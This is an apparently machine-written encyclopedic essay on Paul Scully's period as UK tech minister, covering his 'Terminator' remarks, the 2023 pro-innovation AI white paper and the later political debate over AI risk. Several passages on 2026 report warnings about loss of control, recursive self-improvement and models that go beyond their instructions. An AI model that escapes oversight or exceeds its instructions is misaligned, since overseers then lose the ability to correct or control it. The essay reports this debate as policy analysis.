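# Paul Scully on AI risk and regulation as UK tech minister, 2022–2023

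## Scully's post and the AI debate of 2023

Paul Scully is a former Conservative politician who served as the UK's minister for tech and the digital economy from October 2022 to November 2023. He took the job a month before the release of ChatGPT and left it days after the first international summit on AI safety. During his tenure, the government published its plan for regulating artificial intelligence (AI), and hundreds of scientists and executives signed a warning about the risk of human extinction from AI. Scully granted that AI might turn out very badly, but complained that talk of catastrophe hid the good it was already doing. He told Parliament that existing regulators could handle AI without a new law or a new watchdog.

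The weight of those remarks depends partly on Scully's job, which was more junior than "tech minister" suggests. Throughout his time in tech, he was a Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State, the lowest of the three ranks of minister in British government departments. Ministers of State rank above that, and above them is the Secretary of State, who runs the department and sits in the cabinet.

Scully won the seat of Sutton and Cheam, in south London, in 2015 and joined the government in February 2020 as a junior business minister. None of his earlier posts was in technology. According to his official biography, *Paul Scully*, he moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (the culture department) on 27 October 2022, in Rishi Sunak's first week as prime minister. On 7 February 2023 he transferred to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), where he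 stayed until 13 November 2023. He was also Minister for London throughout this period.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

Scully had been in the tech post for about five weeks when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to the HISTORY.com Editors' *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). It responds to typed questions and instructions with fluent text, using a large language model, a program that learns the patterns of language from enormous quantities of writing. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.

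A model like this is a foundation model, a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that the developer or other firms then adapt to many uses. One model can draft a solicitor's letters, answer a bank's customers and write computer code. Most of the AI that governments had dealt with until then was narrower, such as a program that only looks for tumours in medical scans.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the big laboratories carried on. The signatories also wanted governments to impose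 a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause.

A week later, on 29 March, the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper setting out proposed policy for comment. Its central proposal was to leave AI to existing regulators. White papers take months to prepare, so its timing doesn't show that it was a reply to the letter. But from then on ministers had to defend the plan, which predated the letter, to an audience that had read the letter.

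Some people who wanted a pause were thinking less about the chatbots of 2023 than about what might follow them. OpenAI's declared purpose was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. There was no agreed test for AGI, and people who argued about how close it was often meant different things by the term.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. AGI is a level of ability, while existential risk concerns an outcome, so a person can believe in one without the other. They might expect AGI within a few years and think it safe, or doubt that AGI will ever arrive and still fear that a less capable system could help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

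The idea reached the front pages on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI laboratories, all signed. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, counted more than 350 scientists and industry leaders among the signatories, and suggested that a single sentence was perhaps the only text they would all have signed. That seems right, since the sentence gives no date, probability or policy. The pause letter contained a specific request to laboratories, whereas an executive could sign the extinction statement and go on training larger models.

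Scully made his best-known remarks a week later, on 6 June, at a conference held by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. BBC News reported them in *Technology minister urges caution on AI 'Terminator' warnings*. That same week Sunak announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. It took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War, and dealt mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a joint declaration there. Scully lost his job as minister eleven days after the summit closed.

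### Whose job AI was

At the culture department, Scully was at least partly responsible for AI. The government's page for his first tech post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy*, lists his duties as including the Office for AI, the team of civil servants in charge of AI policy, as well as online harms, digital regulation, online advertising and gambling. He shared responsibility for AI with George Freeman, the science minister at the business department, because the two departments ran the Office for AI jointly.

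That arrangement lasted just over three months. In February 2023 Sunak broke up the business department and created DSIT under Michelle Donelan. The government's announcement, *Science, Innovation and Technology takes top seat at Cabinet table* (2023), presented the change as a way to give innovation a dedicated seat in the cabinet. Scully kept the tech and digital economy title, but AI soon went to another minister. Viscount Camrose, a hereditary peer, joined the department on 7 March, according to his official biography, *Viscount Camrose*. He became Minister for AI and Intellectual Property. CITMA, the professional body for trade mark attorneys, reported in *Peer appointed as IP Minister* (2023) that the role was new and included responsibility for all of DSIT's business in the House of Lords.

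For most of 2023 the UK's AI minister was Camrose, not Scully. The government's *October 2023 List of Ministerial Responsibilities* (2023) puts artificial intelligence and the Office for AI under Camrose. Scully's entry covers online safety, digital markets, tech policy and skills, international strategy, semiconductors, digital identity and the "large scale compute review". That review is the item closest to AI in his entry, since developers of large AI models need a great deal of computing power.

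The government's page for the DSIT post, *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy)*, appears to contradict this, but it describes the brief as held by Scully's successor, Saqib Bhatti. The page lists Scully as a previous holder of the role, and the duties include supporting the government's AI programme in the House of Commons, "including the AI Safety Institute". But the government launched that institute only at the start of November 2023, in the last fortnight of Scully's tenure, and the same wording appears under Bhatti's name in the *April 2024 List of Ministerial Responsibilities* (2024).

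Even so, the line in Bhatti's entry describes fairly well what Scully had already been doing. By convention, ministers speak only in the House to which they belong, so Camrose, a peer, could not answer MPs in the Commons. Someone else from DSIT had to reply when MPs debated AI. Scully did so on 22 May 2023, in the debate that Parallel Parliament's *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023) reproduces, and again on 29 June, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

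Both junior ministers served under the Secretary of State. Chloe Smith held that post for part of 2023, while Donelan was on maternity leave, according to the page for *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (maternity cover)*. On 6 June, the day Scully spoke to techUK, an academic who had advised ministers through the government's AI Council wrote to Smith from the Cambridge Computer Laboratory (2023).

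Press coverage of Scully's departure fits the official division of labour. *Tech and Digital Economy Minister Sacked In Cabinet Reshuffle* (Carter, 2023) credits him with work on the Online Safety Bill, the National Semiconductor Strategy and the Digital Skills Council, which he co-chaired, but does not mention AI. However, Carter covers only the period since DSIT's creation in February 2023, which leaves out Scully's months at the culture department, when he was partly responsible for AI.

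Scully left Parliament at the 2024 general election, and in 2025 he took a paid, part-time seat on the advisory board of DeepGreenX, which describes itself as an "AI-driven infrastructure company" working in green energy, computing power and digital finance. Former ministers had to seek advice on new jobs from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which covered this one in its *Advice Letter* (2025). The committee stressed that its advice was not an endorsement. It saw a general overlap between his old responsibilities and the company's business, but thought there was little risk of the job looking like a reward, because as a minister he had not met DeepGreenX or made any decision specific to it.

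The committee attached four conditions. Scully could not draw on privileged information from his time in office. The other three conditions applied for two years after he left office, until November 2025. He could not lobby the UK government for the company or use his government contacts to give it an unfair advantage. He could not work on its bids for or contracts with the UK government. He also could not lobby contacts he had made in other governments and organisations to win it business or investment.

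According to the letter, DSIT told the committee that Scully had had access to privileged information about tech, digital regulation and AI policy, though it judged that the information was by then out of date, irrelevant or already public. So he had inside knowledge of AI policy even while Camrose held the brief. It is harder to know how far he shaped that policy. As a junior minister whose only formal AI duty was a review of computing power, he probably explained decisions more often than he made them.

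### Speeches and written answers

Scully's views on AI survive in two main forms, and they are good evidence for different things.

A written answer is a minister's published reply to a question that an MP has submitted in writing. MPs asked over 300 written questions per sitting day, on average, in the Parliament of 2019 to 2021, according to the Civil Service blog's *Minding your Ps and Qs* (2021). That is too many for ministers to answer without help. Officials in the House of Commons check that each question is within the rules and allocate it to a department. Policy officials there draft much of the answer, with help from lawyers or analysts if they need it, and the department publishes it online under a minister's name. Readers can infer little from which minister replies, because MPs address their questions to the Secretary of State and a junior colleague often answers, as UK Parliament's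 *Parliamentary Questions* explains.

Individual ministers are still "ultimately responsible and accountable for their answers" and have a duty to correct mistakes, according to the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024), the handbook for civil servants who deal with Parliament. The handbook's current edition is from after Scully's time as minister and the Civil Service blog post is from before it, but nothing suggests that the practice was different in between. A written answer in his name is therefore strong evidence of the government's position that day, but weak evidence of what Scully himself thought.

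If the same sentence about AI regulation appears in answers under Scully's name in March and again in July, the most likely explanation is that officials had a stock of approved wording. The Civil Service blog recommends keeping some "pre-prepared lines to hand". The handbook tells officials to answer the question in front of them and not to repeat existing policy lines, which suggests that the habit is common.

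Speeches and debates are better evidence of what a minister chooses to emphasise. A minister at the despatch box also speaks for the government and is briefed by officials, but has to respond to what other members have just said. Scully began his reply on 29 June by praising Matt Warman, the Conservative who had secured the debate, and then described the contribution of Labour's Alex Davies-Jones as "word soup", a remark that officials presumably had not drafted in advance. A minister is freer still in a conference speech, with no motion to address or opponent to answer, and can largely choose what to dwell on.

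Scully's speeches and written answers from 2023 would not reveal any doubts he may have had about leaving AI to the existing regulators. Under the convention of collective responsibility, ministers defend the government's policy in public, whatever they argued for in private, or they resign.

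## What Scully said about dystopia, utopia and the "Terminator" scenario

Scully spoke on 6 June 2023 at a Westminster conference on digital regulation, not AI in particular. The organiser's page, techUK's *Tech Policy Leadership Conference 2023* (2023), lists data policy, online safety, competition and digital skills among the subjects. The evidence for his remarks on AI is a handful of news reports rather than a transcript. The fullest, LBC's *AI has potential to create ‘dystopia or utopia’, minister says* (2023), quotes fewer than a dozen sentences, and BBC News used a shorter part of the same passage. Neither report shows how long he spent on AI or what came between the quoted lines.

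Scully told the audience that "if we get it wrong" there was "a dystopian point of view that we can follow here", but that there was also a utopian one and "both can be possible". Turning to the previous week's warnings, he said that anyone "only talking about the end of humanity" because of a "rogue, Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good that AI was already doing. (In the *Terminator* films, an AI system called Skynet tries to destroy the human race.) He gave two examples, mapping proteins for medical research and helping with climate change, and said that AI would only get better at both.

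Scully's other remarks quoted by LBC were milder. He wanted "breathing space" to get AI right for society as well as for the industry. He said that many of the white paper's principles "need to be done at an international level", and that Britain had the standing to help because it ranked about third in the world for AI. By "breathing space" he seems to have meant time for policymakers to think, since he didn't propose in any of the quoted remarks that laboratories slow down, although the phrase could be read as a nod to the signatories of the pause letter, published ten weeks earlier.

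The "Terminator" line that made the headlines was one sentence in one speech, and Scully did not repeat it when he answered MPs on 29 June, in the debate that Parallel Parliament reproduces. He began with the benefits, which "we must always remember", and gave examples from the health service: lip-reading software for patients who cannot speak, and a Scottish tool that gives GPs a monthly estimate of which patients are likely to end up in hospital. He then said "there are unique risks, too", which governments had to manage together. In both the speech and the debate, he put the benefits first and acknowledged that the dangers were real.

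### Written answers on the pause letter and AGI

Two written answers in Scully's name give the government's official line on the more dramatic claims about AI. The first, dated 17 April 2023 and available on Parallel Parliament, replied to an MP who had asked the government to respond to the pause letter. Much of its opening paragraph casts doubt on the letter, saying that people had questioned whether some signatures were genuine and that some researchers whose work the letter cited had "apparently raised concerns". The answer also said the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government". This is hard to reconcile with the signatories' call for governments to step in if the laboratories refused.

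In its answer, the government then cited the white paper's promise of a central risk function, a team that would draw on outside experts to monitor future risks, and described this as "aligned with the calls to action" in the letter. This was partly fair, because the signatories wanted better safety rules as well as a pause. But the pause was their main request, and the government neither accepted nor rejected it. Forged signatures would affect the count of the letter's supporters, but they have no bearing on whether a six-month delay was a good idea.

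In June another MP asked what the department was doing about "artificial consciousness", meaning machines that have experiences of their own. The reply of 20 June, also on Parallel Parliament, distinguished AI "as we define and understand it today" from the "concepts" of artificial consciousness and AGI. It described current systems, including generative AI, as programs that infer patterns from data, and said this was not the same as AGI. It also said that experts differed over whether AGI was feasible and how soon it might come. Some people had argued that AGI and artificial consciousness were possible in theory, according to the reply, but "many researchers disagree".

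The answer is confusing because it groups consciousness with AGI, which the MP had not asked about. AGI concerns what a machine can do, whether or not it feels anything, so a researcher who thinks machine consciousness impossible may still expect machines to outperform people at most jobs. A catastrophe would not require either one. The government was right in mid-2023 that experts disagreed about AGI, but that disagreement was a reason for uncertainty, and in its answer the government offered only a "horizon scanning function" to deal with it.

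### Where the £232 billion came from

In a Commons debate on 22 May, transcribed on Parallel Parliament, Scully said AI could raise productivity by up to a third across sectors. He also said that by 2030 it could make the country's GDP 10.3% larger than it would otherwise be, a gain of £232 billion. He named no source, but the GDP figures match those in a 2017 study of the UK economy by the accountancy firm PwC, and his officials very probably found them there.

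The estimate also appears to be old. If £232 billion is 10.3% of GDP, then GDP without AI would be about £2.25 trillion in 2030. The British economy was already bigger than that in cash terms when Scully spoke, so the forecasters must have used prices from several years earlier.

The forecast dates from 2017, so it could not take account of ChatGPT or the models behind it, which had prompted the MPs' debate. It is also an estimate of what might happen if businesses adopted AI widely. It is reasonable as a rough sign that the gains could be large. Scully cited it as a reason for enthusiasm, then immediately said that the MP who had raised the dangers was "absolutely right" to do so.

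### Testing the argument

Put in order, the case Scully made to techUK runs roughly like this:

1. AI could turn out very badly or very well, depending on how people handle it.
2. It is already doing good in medical research and on climate change, and it will do more.
3. People who talk only about extinction lose sight of that good.
4. So the public debate ought to give the benefits their due.

Scully left his listeners to infer the fourth step. In the first, he concedes a point to the people he was criticising, and the third depends heavily on the word "only". Few of those who had signed the extinction statement fitted that description. AlphaFold, the best-known program for mapping proteins, came from DeepMind, whose chief executive had signed the statement a week earlier. The chief executive evidently saw no conflict between building what Scully praised and fearing what Scully wanted people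 to talk about less. The remark is more convincing as a complaint about newspaper headlines.

A bigger gap is that the four steps don't show that extinction is unlikely. Someone who put the chance at one in ten could agree with all four and be just as afraid. Others did claim it was unlikely. In the week of the extinction statement, Lesh wrote in *We shouldn’t take those predicting the AI doomsday too seriously* that those who believed AI would destroy humanity were probably wrong. That autumn Rashik Parmar, chief executive of BCS, the professional body for computing, said that "AI won't grow up like The Terminator". More than 1,300 people had signed BCS's open letter calling AI a force for good rather than an existential threat. Scully claimed less than either Lesh or Parmar, which made his position easier to defend but less reassuring to people who were worried.

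A stronger version of the argument is that governments have limited time, and frightened ones may pass rules that delay useful inventions. If AI is going to find new medicines, delays will also lead to deaths, and people who want to slow it down should take those deaths into account. But this is an argument against the warnings only if the measures that worried people wanted would have restricted the systems producing these benefits.

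The restrictions proposed in 2023 would mostly not have affected programs that map proteins, because these were specialised tools and the warnings were about general-purpose models. Marc Warner, a member of the AI Council, which advised the government, had made this distinction a few days before Scully spoke. He told BBC News that a ban on the most powerful AI might be necessary, but that "narrow AI", such as a system that looks for cancer in medical images, should face the same rules as existing technology. The pause letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so laboratories could have observed the pause in full and kept mapping proteins.

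By the end of 2026 there were stronger examples of both the good and the harm. Methven (2026) wrote in *Who'll Fight for Us Fleshbags in a World of Super-Powerful AI?* that AI had solved decades-old mathematical puzzles and moved on to chemistry, but was also threatening the web's standard methods of encryption. Self (2026) reported in *Burnham* that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that attackers had used AI tools in a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

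Those developments support Scully's prediction that AI would become more useful to science, but they also weaken his case, because AI has become more useful to attackers too. Warner's line only works while the useful and dangerous abilities belong to different systems. If one general-purpose model has both, banning the most powerful models would hold back some research, and a minister could not present that research as the product of a separate, safer kind of AI. These developments are little evidence about extinction, but "both can be possible" still looks right.

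### What others said in 2023

Some of the warnings were about people misusing AI rather than the rogue machine Scully described. Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak and working on the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, had told TalkTV on 5 June that the near-term risks were "actually pretty scary". He said people could already use AI to devise biological weapons or launch large cyber attacks, in an interview that LBC reported alongside Scully's speech. After newspapers seized on his remark that AI could lead to advances that "kill many humans", Clifford said the headlines did not reflect his views. But he still called both short- and long-term risks real and wanted urgent thought about reducing them, while stressing that there was "a wide range of views".

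Ministers also responded differently to the warnings about AI. George Freeman, the science minister, said that the scientists and executives who had warned of its dangers were "right", according to Research Professional News. Scully complained about the tone of the warnings. The two ministers still defended much the same policy, and Freeman also opposed a one-size-fits-all approach to regulation.

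The tone also bothered people outside the government, including some who wanted tougher rules than Scully did. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, spoke at the same conference and told reporters that his company would not join "the fear parade". He wanted less rhetoric and more attention to current problems. Labour's Lucy Powell, then shadow culture secretary, told BBC News that there was a "level of hysteria" in the debate. Yet both were open to licensing for AI. Microsoft had an interest in keeping customers calm because it was selling AI products, but Powell had no such motive, and her position shows that people can dislike talk of doom without favouring light regulation.

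Microsoft's own account of the conference, which includes a section headed "A warning against dystopian narratives", also describes a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The public saw clear benefits in many uses of AI, particularly in health, science and security, but worried about others, such as recruitment and driverless cars. The survey can't show how months of frightening headlines might change those attitudes, but it offers little support for the idea that the public was about to overlook AI's uses.

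Critics who put present harms first shared Scully's irritation with science fiction, but they wanted the conversation to move from extinction to other harms rather than to AI's benefits, as he did. They argued that disaster scenarios distracted people from problems such as racial and gender bias in algorithms. Their case is strong. A person turned down for a job by a biased program has already been harmed, whereas nobody can say when a rogue AI might appear, and politicians who spend their time on rogue AI may never get round to bias. But talk of medical breakthroughs can distract them from bias just as easily.

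The prime minister gave the best reply to Scully from inside the government, though he was not addressing Scully. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said at the Royal Society on 26 October that the "easy speech" would have been about the opportunities, but he felt he owed people honesty about the dangers. Most of the dangers he listed were weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and other crimes, but he said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity might lose control of AI completely. He quoted the extinction statement, then said that nobody needed to lose sleep over it and that some experts thought it would never happen.

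Sunak argued that a small chance of an enormous loss is still worth acting on, especially when some of the people building the technology are giving the warning. This addresses the point Scully had left open, because the argument doesn't depend on extinction being likely. It also allows for AI's benefits, which Sunak discussed for a good part of the speech. Its weakness is that he didn't estimate the chance, and without an estimate it is hard to say how much a government should give up to reduce it. At Bletchley a week later, Michelle Donelan, Scully's Secretary of State, said loss of control was the risk that concerned her most, because its effects would be the gravest. She thought several stages lay between the AI of the day and a Terminator-style outcome.

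### The dispute under Labour

After Labour won the general election of July 2024, its ministers were soon criticising the Conservatives for the same thing Scully had complained about. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, said in an interview reported in UKTN's *UK AI minister blasts Tories for tech fear mongering* that the Conservatives had "spent far too much time talking about doomsday scenarios" and not enough on how people were actually using AI. Her evidence was newspaper front pages, which ministers do not write. She did give the Conservatives credit for founding the AI Safety Institute. Her criticism is partly fair to Sunak, who built a summit around the dangers of AI, but it overlooks his long lists of AI's benefits and Scully's own objection to doomsday talk in 2023.

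The argument grew sharper in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, asked Kanishka Narayan, by then AI minister with a seat in the cabinet, about this claim. Narayan said that such warnings from inside the laboratories had to be taken seriously, but he was more focused on cyber attacks, biological and chemical dangers, and models that go beyond their instructions. He thought the steps needed to turn any of these into an existential threat were "quite significant and severe". Scully never made this argument, which gives a reason to doubt the extreme outcome itself.

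A few days later, Narayan complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle way between that and "boomerism" (PoliticsHome, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). The old objection about present harms also returned. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with damage already done, such as a false intelligence report that could have led to war.

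Burnham then took a much graver line before the committee of MPs on 30 November, saying that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", Self reported. He was thinking of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human direction. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the renamed AI Safety Institute. Its leaders believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They saw "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

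Burnham had better evidence than anything available to ministers in June 2023. The extinction statement was a single sentence signed by famous people, and a minister could reasonably ask what evidence supported it. Burnham had reports from the government's own specialists that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up the work. The nearer dangers that Clifford had described were also growing. Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Even so, the letter warned of a loss of oversight and did not forecast extinction, and Burnham said that it was not "all doom".

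Narayan's emphasis shifted with the prime minister's. By 2 December he was suggesting that he was worried about possible human extinction, Lynch (2026) reported in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. The next day, *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026), in the online magazine spiked, mocked Burnham for wanting to save the world from "a killer AI that doesn't exist". Donald Trump had already dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

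Burnham's cabinet was also divided. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told Sky News that fears about AI were "hyperbolic", according to Methven. On the same day Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic, warned on the BBC of human extinction within a few years. Methven, who is no admirer of the technology companies, accepted that extinction might be a more distant possibility. He complained about Reynolds because he thought rapid social and economic change was close and could see no sign of a plan for it.

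## The case for regulating AI through existing regulators

On 29 March 2023, the day the white paper came out, Scully answered an MP's question about whether the rules on AI were adequate. In his reply, available on Parallel Parliament, he said Britain had until then regulated AI "indirectly", through data protection and competition law and through bodies such as Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises lenders. He said these frameworks overlapped, which in some cases caused "confusion, gaps, and complexities".

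The previous summer, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) had described the same problems in more detail. Britain had no law written specifically for AI, so companies had to work out how other laws applied to it, which was hardest for small firms without lawyers. Two regulators might oversee the same system for the same reason. Regulators also had different powers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could fine a company, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) could not. Some risks were not covered by any regulator. For instance, legal regulators oversee only six kinds of work, so they might not oversee a program that writes wills.

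Ministers decided to address these problems by keeping the existing regulators, giving them shared principles and setting up a central team to coordinate them, rather than creating a single AI regulator. This is usually called a sector-led approach, though the ICO and the EHRC work across every sector. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute made a similar point in published evidence to a parliamentary committee in October 2023. He thought the real choice was between existing regulators and "setting up something new".

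### How the plan would work

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), describes AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. It contains no legal definition because ministers thought a rigid one would soon be out of date. Adaptivity means that a system learns patterns from data, often patterns people can't easily see, and may do things its programmers never planned, which makes its results hard to explain. Autonomy means that it can make some decisions without a person's continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. Each regulator could then write a more detailed definition for its own field.

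Regulators would look at what a system was used for, not at the technology inside it. A chatbot that handles complaints for an online clothes shop needs less scrutiny than a similar one that helps diagnose patients. Regulators would also consider the risks of not using AI, since a hospital that turns down a good diagnostic tool may be endangering patients.

The five principles drew on earlier ones from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In plain terms, they are:

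- Safety, security and robustness: the system works reliably and resists attack, and someone keeps checking it for risks.
- Transparency and explainability: people can find out when an organisation is using AI and how the system reaches its decisions, in as much detail as the risk justifies.
- Fairness: the system complies with the law on matters such as discrimination and data protection, and does not produce unfair commercial outcomes.
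- Accountability and governance: it is clear who answers for the system at each stage, from design to everyday use.
- Contestability and redress: people can challenge a harmful decision and have a way to get it put right.

At first these principles would have no legal force. Regulators would apply them using their existing powers and publish guidance for businesses over the following year. The principles created no new right to compensation or appeal. A regulator that tried to enforce one of them beyond its remit could face a challenge in court, as the white paper acknowledges in a footnote.

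Ministers expected to add a statutory duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. A regulator would need to show that it had considered each principle, but could still decide that its sector needed no action. The duty would apply to regulators, not AI companies. Some regulators had asked for a duty like this because they worried that they lacked the legal basis to take the principles into account. The government reserved the right to drop the idea if the voluntary version worked.

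Ministers differed in how firmly they committed to a statutory duty. Donelan (2023), in *Publication of AI Regulation White Paper*, told MPs that a duty "may be required". In a written answer of 4 July, on Parallel Parliament, Scully said without that qualification that the proposals included "the introduction of a statutory duty on regulators in time".

The government proposed the central functions to deal with the gaps and overlaps. A team in Whitehall would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, watch for new ones and check whether the arrangement was working. It would help regulators interpret the principles consistently and issue joint guidance. It would also advise businesses and the public, and try to keep British rules compatible with those abroad. If a serious risk fell outside every regulator's remit, the team would suggest a remedy, such as extending a regulator's remit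 to cover it.

Self-driving cars had already shown why central government might need to act where existing regulators could not. Britain keeps its roads safe partly by licensing human drivers. No regulator could extend that system to software, so the government had to work on new rules.

The team's remit also included "high impact but low probability" risks, and the white paper gives existential risk from AGI as an example. Scientists and executives warned about this danger two months later. But the team could only monitor the risk and give advice, and had no power to stop a developer.

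The last piece was a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which businesses try out new products under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The government set aside £2 million for it. Ministers wanted to start in one sector, with several regulators working together and tailored advice for companies, and to leave live trials until later. They had a precedent in the FCA's sandbox, which had worked with more than 800 businesses and brought their products to market an estimated 40% faster on average. That is good evidence that sandboxes help companies, but it doesn't show that the products were safer. In an answer of 30 June on Parallel Parliament, Scully also described the sandbox mainly as a way to make the rules easier for businesses to navigate.

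### One model in a bank and a hospital

Suppose a bank and a hospital use the same developer's foundation model, the bank to help decide who gets a loan and the hospital to sort incoming patients by urgency. The example is hypothetical, but the regulators involved all appear in the white paper.

The bank would deal with the FCA on lending, the ICO on customers' personal data and the EHRC on discrimination. The hospital would also deal with the ICO, over patients' records. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) would be involved if the software counted as a medical device, and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals in England, would take an interest in how staff used it. The principles might ask for the following:

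| Principle | The bank | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Tests that the system is reliable and does not leak customers' data | Tests that it does not send urgent cases to the back of the queue |
| Transparency | Tells applicants that it uses AI and can explain a refusal | Gives doctors enough information to know when to overrule it |
| Fairness | Does not offer worse terms because of race or sex | Checks that it works equally well for different groups of patients |
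| Accountability | Decides who answers for the system's lending decisions | Settles with its supplier who is responsible for bad advice |
| Contestability | Lets a rejected applicant challenge the decision | Gives a harmed patient a clear way to complain and seek redress |

The MHRA might reasonably demand much stronger evidence than the FCA, because a bad decision could kill the patient, whereas the applicant could lose a mortgage. That distinction would be hard to make in a single rule for "large language models", so the plan looks sensible on this ground.

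It is much harder to say who would oversee the developer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accepted that large language models were "unlikely to be directly ‘caught’" by any single regulator, and that a defect in one could quickly spread to every product built on it. Data protection rules would still cover any personal data the developer used to train the model. But if the model had a dangerous flaw, the FCA would see a problem with loans and the MHRA a problem with patients, and neither would clearly have the power to make the developer fix it. The central team might be the first to notice that both problems came from the same model.

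Ministers knew about this gap and chose not to close it. They thought it "premature" to take specific action on foundation models and too soon to change who was legally liable for AI. Regulators could still issue guidance to developers. The one more specific idea was to track the computing power developers used for training, perhaps with a legal requirement to report models above a certain size, but this was only a subject for consultation.

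### Why ministers preferred it

Speed was one attraction. Regulators can issue guidance in months and rewrite it when the technology changes, whereas an Act of Parliament often takes years. Even Darren Jones, the Labour MP who challenged Scully on the policy in May, used the Online Safety Bill as an example of how slowly Parliament makes law, saying that by the time it had finished, "the world has already moved on".

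Ministers also trusted regulators to know their own sectors, which seems their best reason. The MHRA had already begun to adapt its rules on medical devices to AI, and a new AI regulator would have had to learn about medicine, lending and much else from scratch. The white paper warns that such a body would "introduce complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with existing ones. But this argument depends on regulators' expertise, and while the FCA knows a lot about loans, no British regulator in 2023 had comparable experience of overseeing companies that build foundation models.

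The government was worried about costs for small firms, which made up almost 90% of businesses in the AI sector. Donelan contrasted the plan with "rigid approaches taken elsewhere" that could put "huge burdens on small business", presumably referring to the EU. Yet some of the people the government consulted in 2022 had argued that rules for foundation models would help small firms by moving liability to the large companies that usually build the models. The government replied that giving developers too much responsibility would hamper innovation. That may be true, but the government's approach leaves start-ups at risk of being held liable for flaws in models they didn't build and can't inspect.

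The government saw regulation as more than a cost, because it thought people would refuse to use AI they did not trust. Felicity Burch, who ran the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, offered some support for judging AI by its use. Her centre's research had found that people were happier with AI when they could see a good purpose for it, and warier when they thought it was only about profit, according to Computer Weekly's *Government and industry figures meet to discuss AI regulation*. It is less clear that principles without legal force would reassure people.

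The technology industry mostly liked the plan. DeepMind, Rolls-Royce, techUK and Microsoft praised or welcomed it in the UK government's press release *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, which accompanied the white paper. Computer Weekly reported that Bea Longworth of the chipmaker Nvidia made the case for it at the techUK conference in June. She said that as companies used AI, the results would show how well current rules coped and where they fell short, and the government could regulate later if it had to. Companies had an interest in rules that put few new demands on them, so their approval shows little more than that the plan was good for business.

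The sector-led approach also had some academic support. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023), an article by Mariarosaria Taddeo, Luciano Floridi and others, concluded that it "could support contextually appropriate" governance of AI, but expressed reservations about central government's role.

In 2023 ministers argued that sector-based oversight would regulate AI better. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended it for a different reason. He argued that Britain depends on American AI and that extra rules could limit its access to the best systems, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*.

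### Scully on the need for a new law

Scully's fullest defence of the policy before the techUK speech came in the Commons on 22 May 2023. Jones agreed with ministers that the rules should be flexible and that Britain should stay attractive to AI companies. He objected to what he took to be their view that "no new legislation is required", and to their reliance on regulators, most of which lacked the necessary staff and expertise, as the Streetguide website's transcript shows.

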